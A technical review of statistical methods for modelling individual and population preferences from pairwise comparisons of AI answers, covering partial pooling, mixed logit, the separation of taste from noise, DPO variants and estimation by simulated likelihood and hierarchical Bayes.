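
| Choices, all for the longer answer | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate | Predicted chance of choosing the longer answer next | Approximate posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ∞ | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 20 | ∞ | 2.13 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
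| 100 | ∞ | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The estimate keeps growing, but slowly, because each further choice of the longer answer is less surprising. The uncertainty also falls slowly, because twenty identical choices carry only 1.9 units of information about θ, while twenty divided evenly between long and short would carry 5. People with θ of 2 and 3 would both choose the longer answer nearly every time, so these comparisons do little to tell them apart. An exact prediction would average over the whole posterior instead of using its peak, but after five choices this only changes the predicted chance from 0.76 to 0.75.

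Any normal prior with a finite variance would give a finite estimate. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package*, put normal priors on the items' values partly for this reason, following a 1977 suggestion by Leonard. But the size of the estimate depends heavily on the variance. If the population variance is τ², the equation becomes θ = nτ²(1 − σ(θ)), so quadrupling the variance has the same effect as quadrupling the number of choices. After five choices, a variance of 4 gives an estimate of 2.13, and a variance of 100 gives 4.67, which means the person is predicted to choose the longer answer 99% of the time. An analyst who picks a very wide prior to be neutral would therefore be nearly certain of this person's choices after seeing only five. This is a good reason to estimate τ² from many people.

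### Complete pooling flattens the average person's tastes

With numerical scores, the average of everyone's data was a good estimate of μ. With comparisons, fitting one ordinary Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices gives the wrong estimate of the average person's tastes, even with unlimited data. In the example above, where the log-odds had mean 1 and variance 1 across people, a person with average tastes would choose the longer answer 73% of the time, but the share across the population was 69.7%. The share is lower because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, so people with unusually strong tastes for length raise it by less than people with unusually weak tastes lower it.

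*Detecting differentially methylated regions in bisulfite sequencing data using quasi-binomial mixed models* (2021), a genetics paper, gives a short derivation of the size of the effect. We can describe a person as choosing the longer answer whenever their log-odds plus a random error from a logistic distribution exceed zero. A normal distribution with variance 1/0.35 closely matches that error. If the log-odds also vary normally across people, with mean m and variance s², the two variances add. Converting back to the logistic scale gives

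pooled log-odds ≈ m / √(1 + 0.35s²).

When s = 1 the factor is about 0.86, and when s = 2 it is about 0.65. If a person with average tastes has log-odds of 2 for choosing the longer answer, they would choose it 88% of the time. If s = 2, the population as a whole would choose it only about 78% of the time.

In the Vienna data, 250 of the 303 students chose London over Stockholm, 34 chose Stockholm and 19 had no preference. Cattelan fitted a model in which each student has their own liking for each university, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Its estimates imply that 82% of students would choose London, close to the actual 83%, and that a student with exactly average tastes would do so 99.6% of the time. On this reading, most of the students who did not choose London had different tastes, rather than average tastes and a moment of wavering.

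The flattening can change the ranking of answers because it doesn't shrink every coefficient equally. When people differ on several features, s² is dᵀTd, which depends on the comparison. Suppose the average tastes for length and tables are both 1, everyone agrees about tables, and tastes for length have a variance of 4. For answers that differ by one unit in only one of these features, the pooled log-odds are 1 for tables and about 0.65 for length. A pooled model would therefore give tables about one and a half times as much weight as length, even though the average person cares about them equally. Doubling the difference in length would raise the pooled log-odds only to about 0.8, so no single coefficient for length fits both comparisons.

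A pooled model can fit the overall choice shares perfectly and still understate the strength of people's typical tastes. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews a bell-shaped distribution discovered by Wang and Louis. If people's log-odds deviate from the average according to this distribution, the pooled choices follow an exact logistic model with every coefficient multiplied by the same factor below one. An analyst needs several choices from the same person to detect differences between people.

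*Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference* (Heagerty and Zeger, 2000) distinguishes coefficients that describe how the population average changes from coefficients that describe how one person's probability changes. The pooled coefficients are of the first kind, which is what a developer needs to predict what share of users will prefer an answer. Heagerty and Zeger also find that population-level coefficients depend less on hard-to-check assumptions about how people differ. But partial pooling needs the person-level mean μ. Shrinking each person's coefficients toward those of a completely pooled reward model would pull them toward values that are too small and, in cases like the one above, toward the wrong balance between features. The analyst should instead estimate μ and T together from the mixed logit likelihood.

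### Taste and scale

People also differ in how consistently they choose. Suppose Ruth and another user, Lena, both value length twice as much as tables, but Lena reads hastily and is more easily swayed by things outside the model. We can write each person's coefficients as θ_j = λ_j α_j, where α_j holds the person's tastes and λ_j is their scale. Ruth might have coefficients of 2 and 1, and Lena coefficients of 1 and 0.5. Both sets of coefficients rank answers in the same order, but Lena's choices are closer to 50/50.

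Only the product λ_j α_j affects the probability of a choice. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude that a logit model perfectly confounds the two. A small coefficient for length may mean that Lena cares little about length, or that she cares about it but chooses erratically. With several features we can compare the ratios of her coefficients, but if all of them are small, we cannot tell from her choices alone whether her preferences are weak or her choices are noisy. This ambiguity doesn't affect which answer is best for her, since that depends only on the ratios. It does matter when a developer adds up rewards across users, because Lena's preferences would then count half as much as Ruth's.

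Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that when people differ in scale, all their coefficients are larger or smaller together, which creates correlations between them. A mixed logit with a full covariance matrix T allows for these correlations, but it cannot show how much of a correlation comes from scale, because tastes can be correlated for other reasons. For example, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing. This complicates the advice to simplify T when there are many features, because assuming that tastes are uncorrelated also assumes that everyone has the same scale. Hess and Rose warn that such a model is likely to mistake differences in scale for differences in taste.

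The opposite simplification is to let scale vary and give everyone the same tastes. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model of this kind for eight psychiatric experts' ratings of possible answers to clinical questions. Each expert has an offset and a slope that multiplies the shared differences between answers. Experts can differ in how sharply they separate good answers from bad ones, but they share one ranking. That assumption is easier to defend for clinical judgement than for taste in writing style. Hess and Train caution that if tastes do vary, the estimated variation in scale will partly reflect differences in taste, so a better fit does not show that people differ in scale.

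Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring random scale into language-model training. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the log of the ratio between the model's probability of an answer and a reference model's probability as the answer's reward. The predicted chance of the observed choice is σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in reward and β is a fixed number that sets the strength of preference. MixDPO makes β random and minimizes the average over comparisons of

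−log E_β[ σ(βΔr) ],

where β follows a lognormal or a gamma distribution whose parameters the training also learns.

Imai and colleagues tested this on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, with three datasets. They measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training. For Pythia on PRISM, the win rate was 51.1% with DPO, 59.6% with the lognormal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. For Llama on PRISM, the gains over DPO were less than three percentage points. The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the gamma version did worse than DPO in three. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the gamma version instead of DPO lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2% for Pythia and from 71.6% to 54.9% for Llama.

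Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of β as a measure of how much preference strength varies. It was generally lower on the Anthropic data than on the other two datasets. Hess and Train's warning applies here too, since variation in tastes could also raise the estimated variance.

MixDPO does not estimate anything about individuals. It averages over β separately for each comparison without using who made it, so randomly reassigning the comparisons to different people would leave the objective unchanged. For any given distribution of β, the average E_β[σ(βΔr)] is another S-shaped curve in Δr, so MixDPO is in effect complete pooling with that curve in place of σ. Its gains on PRISM are therefore not evidence for partial pooling. Because β is always positive, the model also assumes that everyone prefers the same answer and differs only in how strongly, so it could represent Ruth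 and Lena but not Ruth and Omar, who want opposite things. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

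## How can real differences in taste be told apart from noise?

The pooling weight depends on the between-person variance τ², so an analyst has to estimate how much of the disagreement in the data comes from people wanting different things. When each person gives repeated scores, the analyst can estimate the noise from the scatter of those scores and subtract it. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, and one comparison per person doesn't show how much that person's answers would vary if the comparison were repeated.

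### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose we ask a large number of people to choose once between answers A and B, and 70% choose A. This could be because everyone mildly prefers A and would choose it 70% of the time, or because 70% of people would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. With only one vote from each person, any set of results has the same probability under both explanations. Collecting single votes from ten thousand more people would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but it wouldn't help us tell which explanation is right.

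Completely pooling the reward model loses nothing in the wavering population, where τ² is zero, but in the divided population it gives 30% of people the answer they don't want every time.

Now ask everyone to judge the same pair again, long enough afterwards that they have forgotten their first choice.

| Population | Choose A twice | Choose B twice | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 49% | 9% | 42% |
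| Partly divided: two thirds choose A 90% of the time, one third 30% | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Divided: 70% always choose A, 30% never do | 70% | 30% | 0% |

All three populations give A 70% of the votes, and in all three, two different people disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). They differ in how often one person switches. If p_j is the probability that person j chooses A, then

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person switches) = 2 Var(p_j).

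In the partly divided population the gap is 16 percentage points, so Var(p_j) is 0.08. With 100 people the switching rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so even a small retest would usually be enough to distinguish this population from the wavering one. Converting Var(p_j) to a variance in log-odds requires a model. If the log-odds of choosing A vary normally across people with variance s², the switching rate divided by the rate between people is roughly 1/√(1 + 0.35s²), which is also the factor by which complete pooling flattens tastes. The ratio in this population is 0.62, so s² is roughly between 4 and 5.

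The two judgements can be about different pairs. In a population split equally between people like Ruth and people like Omar, someone who chose the longer answer in one pair will choose the longer answer in a different pair 61% of the time, if the answers in each pair are one unit apart in length. The figure would be 50% if nobody cared about length. The mixed logit estimates its covariance matrix from this kind of consistency.

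Repeating a pair measures something slightly different from varying it, though. Ruth might reliably prefer one long answer because it mentions her home town. Her reaction would look like a stable preference if she saw the same pair again, but like noise around her taste for length if she compared other answers. Treating it as noise is better for predicting her choices between new answers.

### What anonymous votes leave open

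*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves the general version of this result and adds the possibility that some people have no preference and choose only because the interface forces them to. The paper assumes that these people choose by flipping a fair coin. In the 70–30 example, up to 60% of people could have no preference, provided the other 40% all choose A. We learn only the average preference from anonymous votes, so Var(p_j) could be anything from 0 to 0.21 and the share of people without a preference anything from 0 to 60%, although a high value of one limits the other.

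Two additions to the data resolve the ambiguity. Repeated judgements by the same person identify the persistent disagreement (unlimited data would determine it exactly), and a "no preference" button identifies the share of people without a preference. The proof assumes that each person's preferences stay fixed between repeats and that, given those preferences, the two answers are independent. Real annotators may not satisfy these assumptions, and Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data that do.

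Differences in taste matter even to a developer who wants a single reward model for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not reveal even the ranking of answers by average reward, with every user weighted equally. The result applies whenever there are at least two answers, at least two types of user, and choice probabilities that vary continuously with the difference in reward.

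Suppose A wins 55% of the votes against B. This would happen if everyone valued A 0.2 more than B, since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. It would also happen if 70% of people valued A 1.25 more and the other 30% valued B 4 more. In the second case, B has the higher average reward, by about 0.3.

Shirali and colleagues show that, with complete pooling and unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative, a quantity called the Borda count. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first. The ranking can also change with the mix of alternatives the developer sampled.

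They also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate, from anonymous data, how much the difference in reward between two answers varies across users. M-estimators are methods that minimize an average loss over the data, which covers maximum likelihood and most practical learning methods. Linking each judgement to one other by the same person is enough for an approximation,

variance of the reward difference ≈ Var(p_j) / σ′(Δ)²,

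where Δ is the average difference in reward and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. In the population of Ruths and Omars, Var(p_j) is 0.053 and the slope at zero is 1/4, so the formula gives 0.85 when the true variance is 1. It treats the logistic curve as a straight line and becomes less accurate as people differ more.

Some reward models produce a variance from pooled votes that is easy to mistake for τ². *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of either. The paper fixes the scale by adding two absolute labels per answer, for whether it clears a low and a high standard of quality. However, the variance still describes each answer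 rather than any person, and it mixes differences between people with the noise within each person's judgments.

### Choosing among three answers

Rankings of three or more answers appear to offer one way around the need for identities. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says such rankings are necessary to identify how annotators differ, and credits the result to Qin and colleagues. The result comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025), which proves something narrower than the survey reports.

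Their counterexample for two answers is essentially the case of Ruth and Omar. If half of the population has tastes θ and the other half has tastes −θ, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever θ is. One comparison per person therefore cannot distinguish people with strong, opposite tastes from people who don't care.

Now suppose each person picks a favorite from a short, a medium and a long answer, each one unit longer than the last. Ruth picks the long one 67% of the time, the medium one 24% and the short one 9%, and Omar's figures are the reverse. Overall, the medium answer gets 24% of the votes. It would get 33% if nobody cared about length, and under 5% if their tastes were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. The medium answer's share of the votes can therefore be used to measure how far apart people's tastes are, even when each person votes only once.

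In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) had already proved the general result that choice data can determine the distribution of taste coefficients in a mixed logit without assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem holds when people choose among at least three options, the options' features vary freely over some region around zero, tastes are independent of which options a person sees, and the moments of the taste distribution do not grow too fast (a normal distribution meets this last condition).

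The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, which here means that reward is θ times length. Only this assumption rules out the possibility that everyone has the same mild dislike of medium-length answers, which could produce exactly the same votes on these three answers as we see for Ruth and Omar. With a second judgement from each person, we could check this directly.

Three answers aren't necessary either, although Raheja and Pochhi write that they are. The counterexample covers one comparison per person, and it fails once we can link two comparisons to the same person, because Ruth and Omar each tend to repeat their choice of length. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves prove that enough varied comparisons from one person identify that person's tastes. They object that the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features, which is true when estimating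 each person's tastes separately, but estimating τ² for one feature takes far fewer comparisons per person.

Their experiment suggests that offering three options instead of two helps only modestly. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. For the two opposed groups, their method predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when users chose among three options, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose between two. For the remaining group, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%. A choice among three options also conveys more information than a choice between two, so identification may not explain the whole gain.

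### How often people disagree with themselves

Few studies have directly measured the noise in one person's judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them, included a small retest. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Their choices were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%, 34 of 46) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%, 17 of 29).

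If people chose their usual favorite with the same probability in every comparison, that probability would have to be 80% to produce 68% agreement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. Under this model, people with moderate preferences would be this inconsistent even if they answered carefully.

The 15-percentage-point gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain, with a standard error of about 11 points even before allowing for only ten people having made all the judgements. The researchers nevertheless fitted their reward model only to strong preferences. This probably removes some noise, but it also makes people look more decisive than they are, which would tend to exaggerate their estimated tastes. Because participants judged answers to their own past queries, the 32% of choices that did not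 repeat can't be compared with how often different people disagree on the same pairs, so the retest measures noise but not τ².

In PRISM, some participants happened to rate nearly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 such pairs of ratings and counted 136 (20%) as inconsistent because the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. That average is hard to reconcile with 80% of the pairs differing by less than 15 points, so neither number is a safe basis for estimating noise variance.

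They then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no real preference behind them, as when one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They judged another 32% to be preferences that people had constructed on the spot, 9% to be errors in doing the task, and one case (2%) to be a genuine but unsettled view. These percentages apply only to repeats that differed by at least 15 points, so 57% is not the share of non-attitudes among all PRISM ratings. Any estimate of noise would also need the identical repeats that agreed, which this selection leaves out.

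PluriHarms, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analyze, allows a comparison without that selection. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and some prompts were paraphrases of each other. In 281 cases, the same person rated two paraphrases. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Some of the larger gaps may be real reactions to the wording.

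The less consistent half of these raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. The normal model for partial pooling assumes that the noise in a person's data is unrelated to their tastes. If noisier people have different tastes, the model shrinks their estimates toward an overall mean that is wrong for them, and it shrinks their estimates the most. Part of the relationship between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artifact, however, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

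*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) estimates variance between people directly. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason and one from a model without that training. The researchers fitted 18 logistic models, one for each combination of three model pairings and six questions. Each logistic model had a random effect for the story pair and another for the annotator, which captures a general leaning toward the reasoning model's stories. Annotator variance exceeded pair variance in 12 of the 18 fits, and the medians were 0.38 for annotators and 0.28 for pairs.

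On the log-odds scale, a variance of 0.38 means that someone one standard deviation above an even split would choose the reasoning model's story about 65% of the time. Each fit has 20 judgements per person, which gives a sampling variance of roughly 0.2, so the pooling weight on a person's own leaning would be about 0.66. But with seven people, the 0.38 estimate has a standard error of about 0.33. The 18 fits also share annotators, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

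Agreement between these annotators was 54%, barely above chance. The researchers attribute this to people weighting the qualities of a story differently, and note that most annotators' overall preferences closely tracked at least one of their ratings of specific qualities. That pattern may not reflect stable taste, because annotators answered all six questions about a pair together and a passing impression could have influenced every answer. No annotator read the same story twice, so a lasting reaction to a particular story can't be told apart from momentary noise.

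### Habits and moods

A retest can show that something about a person's ratings persists, but not that it reflects a taste for certain answers. If Ruth gives most answers 90 and Omar gives most answers 50, their scores will differ reliably even if they like the same things. Comparing answers that a person scored in the same turn removes a constant offset like this one, and calibrating each person's rating scale can remove more. People can also have habits when choosing between answers, such as a tendency to click the one on the left, which could be mistaken for a taste for length if the longer answer usually appeared there.

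Differences in how people read the question are harder to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Each annotator may apply their own reading with perfect consistency, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. This hardly matters for predicting ratings, but it matters a great deal if the developer gives each person the kind of answer their ratings seem to favor.

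If Ruth wants detail while researching a trip and brevity a month later, the change will look like noise in a retest, even though her choices were consistent each time. But if all her data come from a single sitting, her mood that day will look like a lasting taste.

Passing moods can make the pooling weight much too high. Suppose that between-person variance within one session is 1, but half of it comes from moods that will pass by next month. With a sampling variance of 0.25, an analyst who sees only that session would put a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 on Ruth's own estimate. The best weight for predicting what she will want next month is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Collecting several judgements from each person in two or more sessions would separate moods from lasting tastes, since moods create agreement within a session and lasting tastes also create it across sessions. The sessions should be far enough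 apart that people don't remember and repeat their earlier choices.

### What a dataset must contain

Partial pooling needs a persistent identifier for each person, which can be a pseudonym, and at least two judgements from many of those people. A dataset that records only vote totals, such as seven out of ten annotators preferring A, is inadequate however many annotators it used, because it does not link each person's votes across comparisons.

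The best way to divide a fixed number of judgements among people depends on the noise. Suppose the between-person variance, τ², is 1 and the noise variance is 4 per judgement, which is about the lowest that a comparison between answers one unit apart can give. With 4,000 judgements, four from each of 1,000 people would estimate τ² with a standard error of about 0.09, while forty from each of 100 people would give 0.16. One from each of 4,000 people would not be enough to separate the two variances. The best number per person for estimating τ², here four or five, is close to the number of observations that carry as much information as the population distribution. Estimating one particular person's tastes well takes more judgements from that person.

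The comparisons must also vary each feature separately, unlike in the earlier example, where long answers always came with tables. Ideally, the developer would assign comparisons to people at random. If people who like long answers mostly see long answers, because they write the prompts or choose the model, differences in what people see can look like differences in taste.

To check for noise, a smaller subset could have many people judge the same pairs, so that disagreement between people and within a person is measured on the same answers. Some of them would judge those pairs again days or weeks later, with the order of the answers randomized and an option to report no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

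## How are the population distribution and the individual estimates computed?

The mixed logit likelihood contains an integral over possible tastes for every person, and each integral depends on the unknown population mean μ and covariance T. Econometricians usually approximate the integrals by simulation, search for the μ and T that make everyone's choices most likely, and then estimate each person's tastes. Marketing researchers more often use hierarchical Bayes, which infers μ, T and everyone's tastes together.

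### Maximum simulated likelihood

Start with trial values of μ and T, and draw R taste vectors θ_1, …, θ_R from N(μ, T). For each draw, compute the probability of all the choices that person j made,

P_j(θ) = Π_i σ(θ · d_i),

and average over the draws:

L_j(μ, T) ≈ (1/R) Σ_r P_j(θ_r).

An optimizer adjusts μ and T to maximize the simulated log-likelihood, which is the sum of log L_j over people. Fresh random draws at every step would add noise to this objective, so programs draw standard normal vectors z_r once and compute θ_r = μ + C z_r at each step, where C is a matrix with CCᵀ = T.

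The logarithm of a noisy mean is too low on average, so using too few draws biases the estimates. According to Revelt and Train, the estimates converge to the true values, with approximately normal errors, if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of observations. They use Halton sequences, which cover the distribution more evenly than random draws.

### Reweighting the draws for one person

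Once μ and T are known, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of one person's tastes:

p(θ | j's choices, μ, T) = P_j(θ) N(θ; μ, T) / L_j(μ, T).

Revelt and Train compute its mean by reusing draws from the population. Each draw gets a weight proportional to how well it explains the person's choices:

estimate of θ_j ≈ Σ_r P_j(θ_r) θ_r / Σ_r P_j(θ_r).

In the earlier example, Ruth chose the longer answer four times out of five. Three draws from the population, which has mean 0 and variance 1, might be −1, 0 and 1.

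| Draw of θ | Probability of Ruth's five choices | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0038 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.0313 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.0768 | 69% |

The weighted average is 0.65. With unlimited draws it would be 0.72, slightly above the most probable value of 0.68 because the distribution is skewed. The three draws give probabilities of 27%, 50% and 73% that Ruth will choose the longer answer next, and averaging these with the same weights gives 65%.

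An estimate from these three draws always lies between −1 and 1, whatever Ruth chooses. Estimates for people with unusual tastes therefore need many draws. So do estimates for people who have made many choices, because few of the draws will explain all of those choices well. In Revelt and Train's simulations, 1,000 draws did as well as 10,000, while 100 did slightly worse, especially with many choices per person.

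If we insert the best estimates of μ and T into this formula, the method is empirical Bayes and ignores the uncertainty about the population. Revelt and Train also describe a version with an outer loop, which draws many values of μ and T from the approximate sampling distribution of the estimates, repeats the reweighting for each draw, and averages the results.

### Hierarchical Bayes

Hierarchical Bayes places priors on μ and T. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (Dressler, 2026) describes the usual setup, with a normal prior for μ and an inverse Wishart prior for T. The inverse Wishart is a distribution over covariance matrices, with a matrix Ψ that sets its location and a number ν that sets how much weight the prior has relative to the data.

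The algorithm produces a long sequence of draws of all the unknowns. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, set out the steps, which repeat thousands of times:

1. Draw each person's θ_j, given their choices and the current μ and T.
2. Draw μ, given everyone's current θ_j and T. With a flat prior and N people, this is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean is the average of the θ_j and whose covariance is T/N.
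3. Draw T, given everyone's current θ_j and μ. This is a draw from an inverse Wishart distribution with ν + N in place of ν and Ψ + Σ_j (θ_j − μ)(θ_j − μ)ᵀ in place of Ψ.

Gibbs sampling draws each unknown in turn, given the current values of the others. Drawing μ and T is easy, but no standard routine draws directly from the distribution of θ_j, because its density is proportional to the product of logistic choice probabilities and a normal density. Most programs use a Metropolis step instead. They add a small random step to the current θ_j and compare the product P_j(θ) N(θ; μ, T) at the new and old values. If the product is higher at the new value, they accept that value. Otherwise, they accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old, and keep the old value if they reject it.

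For example, suppose Ruth's current value is 0 and the program proposes 1. Her choices are about 2.5 times as probable at 1, but the population density there is only 0.61 times as high. The product is 1.49, so the program accepts. It would accept a proposal to move back from 1 to 0 67% of the time. Over many iterations, the program visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst discards the early draws, which still depend on the starting point, and averages the rest to estimate θ_j.

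Successive draws resemble each other, so 20,000 of them carry less information than 20,000 independent ones. Bierlaire (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation for Discrete Choice Models*, calculates the equivalent number of independent draws by dividing the number of draws by 1 + 2 Σ_k ρ_k, where ρ_k is the correlation between draws k iterations apart. If ρ_k = 0.9^k, the 20,000 draws are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. Bierlaire recommends Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log posterior to propose longer moves that are still likely to be accepted. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is now the default in the Bayesian programs Stan and PyMC.

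Some Bradley–Terry models can be sampled without a Metropolis step. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, treat each comparison as a race in which stronger items tend to finish sooner. They add the winning times as extra unknowns, which lets them draw both the times and the items' strengths from gamma distributions. But their method estimates one strength per item, not each person's taste coefficients.

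### The prior on the covariance

The prior on T can determine how much pooling occurs. One common default sets ν to three more than the number of coefficients and Ψ to ν times the identity matrix. With 17 coefficients, as in the Arena study by Fradkin and colleagues, ν and the diagonal entries of Ψ are all 20.

Suppose the true variance of each taste is 0.1 and we know everyone's tastes exactly. With 50 people, the sum of squares for one taste is about 5, and the posterior mean of its variance is (20 + 5) / (20 + 50 − 18) = 0.48, almost five times too large. With 1,000 people it is 0.12. If a person's own estimate has a sampling variance of 0.5, the overestimate with 50 people raises the pooling weight from 0.17 to 0.49. In practice we know people's tastes only roughly, so the data constrain T less and the prior matters more.

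The result also depends on the units of the features. If we measure length in hundreds of words instead of words, each length coefficient becomes 100 times larger, so a prior variance of 1 is a different assumption. An analyst should put the features on comparable scales before choosing Ψ, then refit the model with a different prior to see whether the pooling changes.

Other priors treat the standard deviations and correlations separately. Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice*, compare two. One combines broad priors on the standard deviations with a uniform distribution over correlation matrices. The other, by Huang and Wand, gives each correlation a uniform marginal distribution. They call the prior on the covariance "particularly impactful" but found that switching between these two made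 little difference in their simulations. Those simulations had at least 100 groups with 100 observations each, so they are a weak test of how much the choice matters when each person has made only seven comparisons.

Bierlaire suggests comparing the spread of each parameter's prior and posterior distributions. If the posterior for a variance is nearly as wide as its prior, the prior has set the amount of pooling.

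### Where the two methods agree and differ

For any given μ and T, simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes give the same distribution for a person's tastes. But the simplest classical method uses a single best estimate of μ and T, while hierarchical Bayes averages over all values that are plausible given the data and the prior. Averaging typically gives wider intervals for each person, particularly when the population is small. Maximum likelihood can also estimate a variance of exactly zero, whereas an inverse Wishart prior rules out zero.

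Huber and Train compared hierarchical Bayes with simulated likelihood on data from 361 households that chose among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. Each household made 12 choices, and the researchers used 11 to fit a model with six normally distributed coefficients and a full covariance matrix. The two methods' household estimates had a correlation of 0.975 for the price coefficient and higher correlations for the other five. The average predicted probability of the supplier chosen in the twelfth choice was 0.630 with hierarchical Bayes and 0.629 with simulated likelihood. Hierarchical Bayes correctly predicted 71% of these choices and simulated likelihood 72%, and the two methods made the same prediction for more than 96% of households.

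This is good evidence that the choice of method matters little with hundreds of people, about ten choices per person and few coefficients. But *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), a replication study, points out that people believe the two methods give similar estimates mainly because of this one dataset. The calculation above suggests that with 17 coefficients and 50 people, the prior could easily make the estimates differ.

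Researchers often choose between hierarchical Bayes and simulated likelihood for practical reasons. Huber and Train report that the optimizers used for simulated likelihood sometimes stop short of the maximum, particularly when tastes have a lognormal distribution. Hierarchical Bayes does not have to find a maximum. It also handles a full covariance matrix more easily, whereas users of simulated likelihood often set the correlations to zero to save computing time. However, simulated likelihood makes it easier to replace the normal distribution with another.

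### Checking the individual estimates against the population

If the model is right, averaging everyone's individual posterior distributions should reproduce the population distribution. Revelt and Train use this as a check. A mismatch can mean that the population distribution has a different shape from the one assumed, the simulation used too few draws, the sample is small, or the optimizer stopped at a local maximum.

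The check requires full posterior distributions, because point estimates vary less than true tastes. In the normal model for scores, the posterior means have variance ωτ² across people. Each person's posterior variance is ωv, which equals (1 − ω)τ², so the two variances add up to τ². When ω is 0.5, a histogram of the personal estimates shows only half the true variance between people.

Agreement between the averaged posteriors and the fitted population may also be weak evidence that the population is normal. When an analyst fits a normal population with an unrestricted T by maximum likelihood, the averaged posteriors automatically have mean μ and covariance T, so a mismatch in either means that the computation went wrong. Evidence against the normal shape has to come from other features, such as skewness or two separate peaks. For a population of Ruths and Omars, the average would show two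 peaks if everyone had made hundreds of comparisons. With five comparisons each, every individual posterior would still look much like the normal prior, and so would their average.

### What makes this hard at scale

With 10,000 people and 17 coefficients each, every iteration of hierarchical Bayes updates 170,000 coefficients and goes through all the choices. Random steps in many dimensions must also be small, or the program will reject nearly all of them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves more efficiently, but Zhang and colleagues note that it must compute a slope for every random coefficient, which is slow when there are many.

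Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, usually normal, and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. One version gives each person their own normal distribution and treats it as independent of μ and T. Another trains a neural network to compute the mean and covariance of each person's distribution from that person's data.

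Zhang and colleagues instead calculate each person's distribution from a quadratic approximation to their log-likelihood. Let a_j be a guess at the person's tastes, g_j the slope of the log-likelihood there, and H_j its curvature with the sign reversed. The approximate posterior is then normal with

V_j = (H_j + T⁻¹)⁻¹ and m_j = V_j (H_j a_j + g_j + T⁻¹μ),

where V_j is the covariance and m_j the mean. This is the precision-weighted average from the model for scores, with H_j as the precision of the person's own data. The algorithm saves time by recalculating these quantities only once every 20 steps at first, and less often later.

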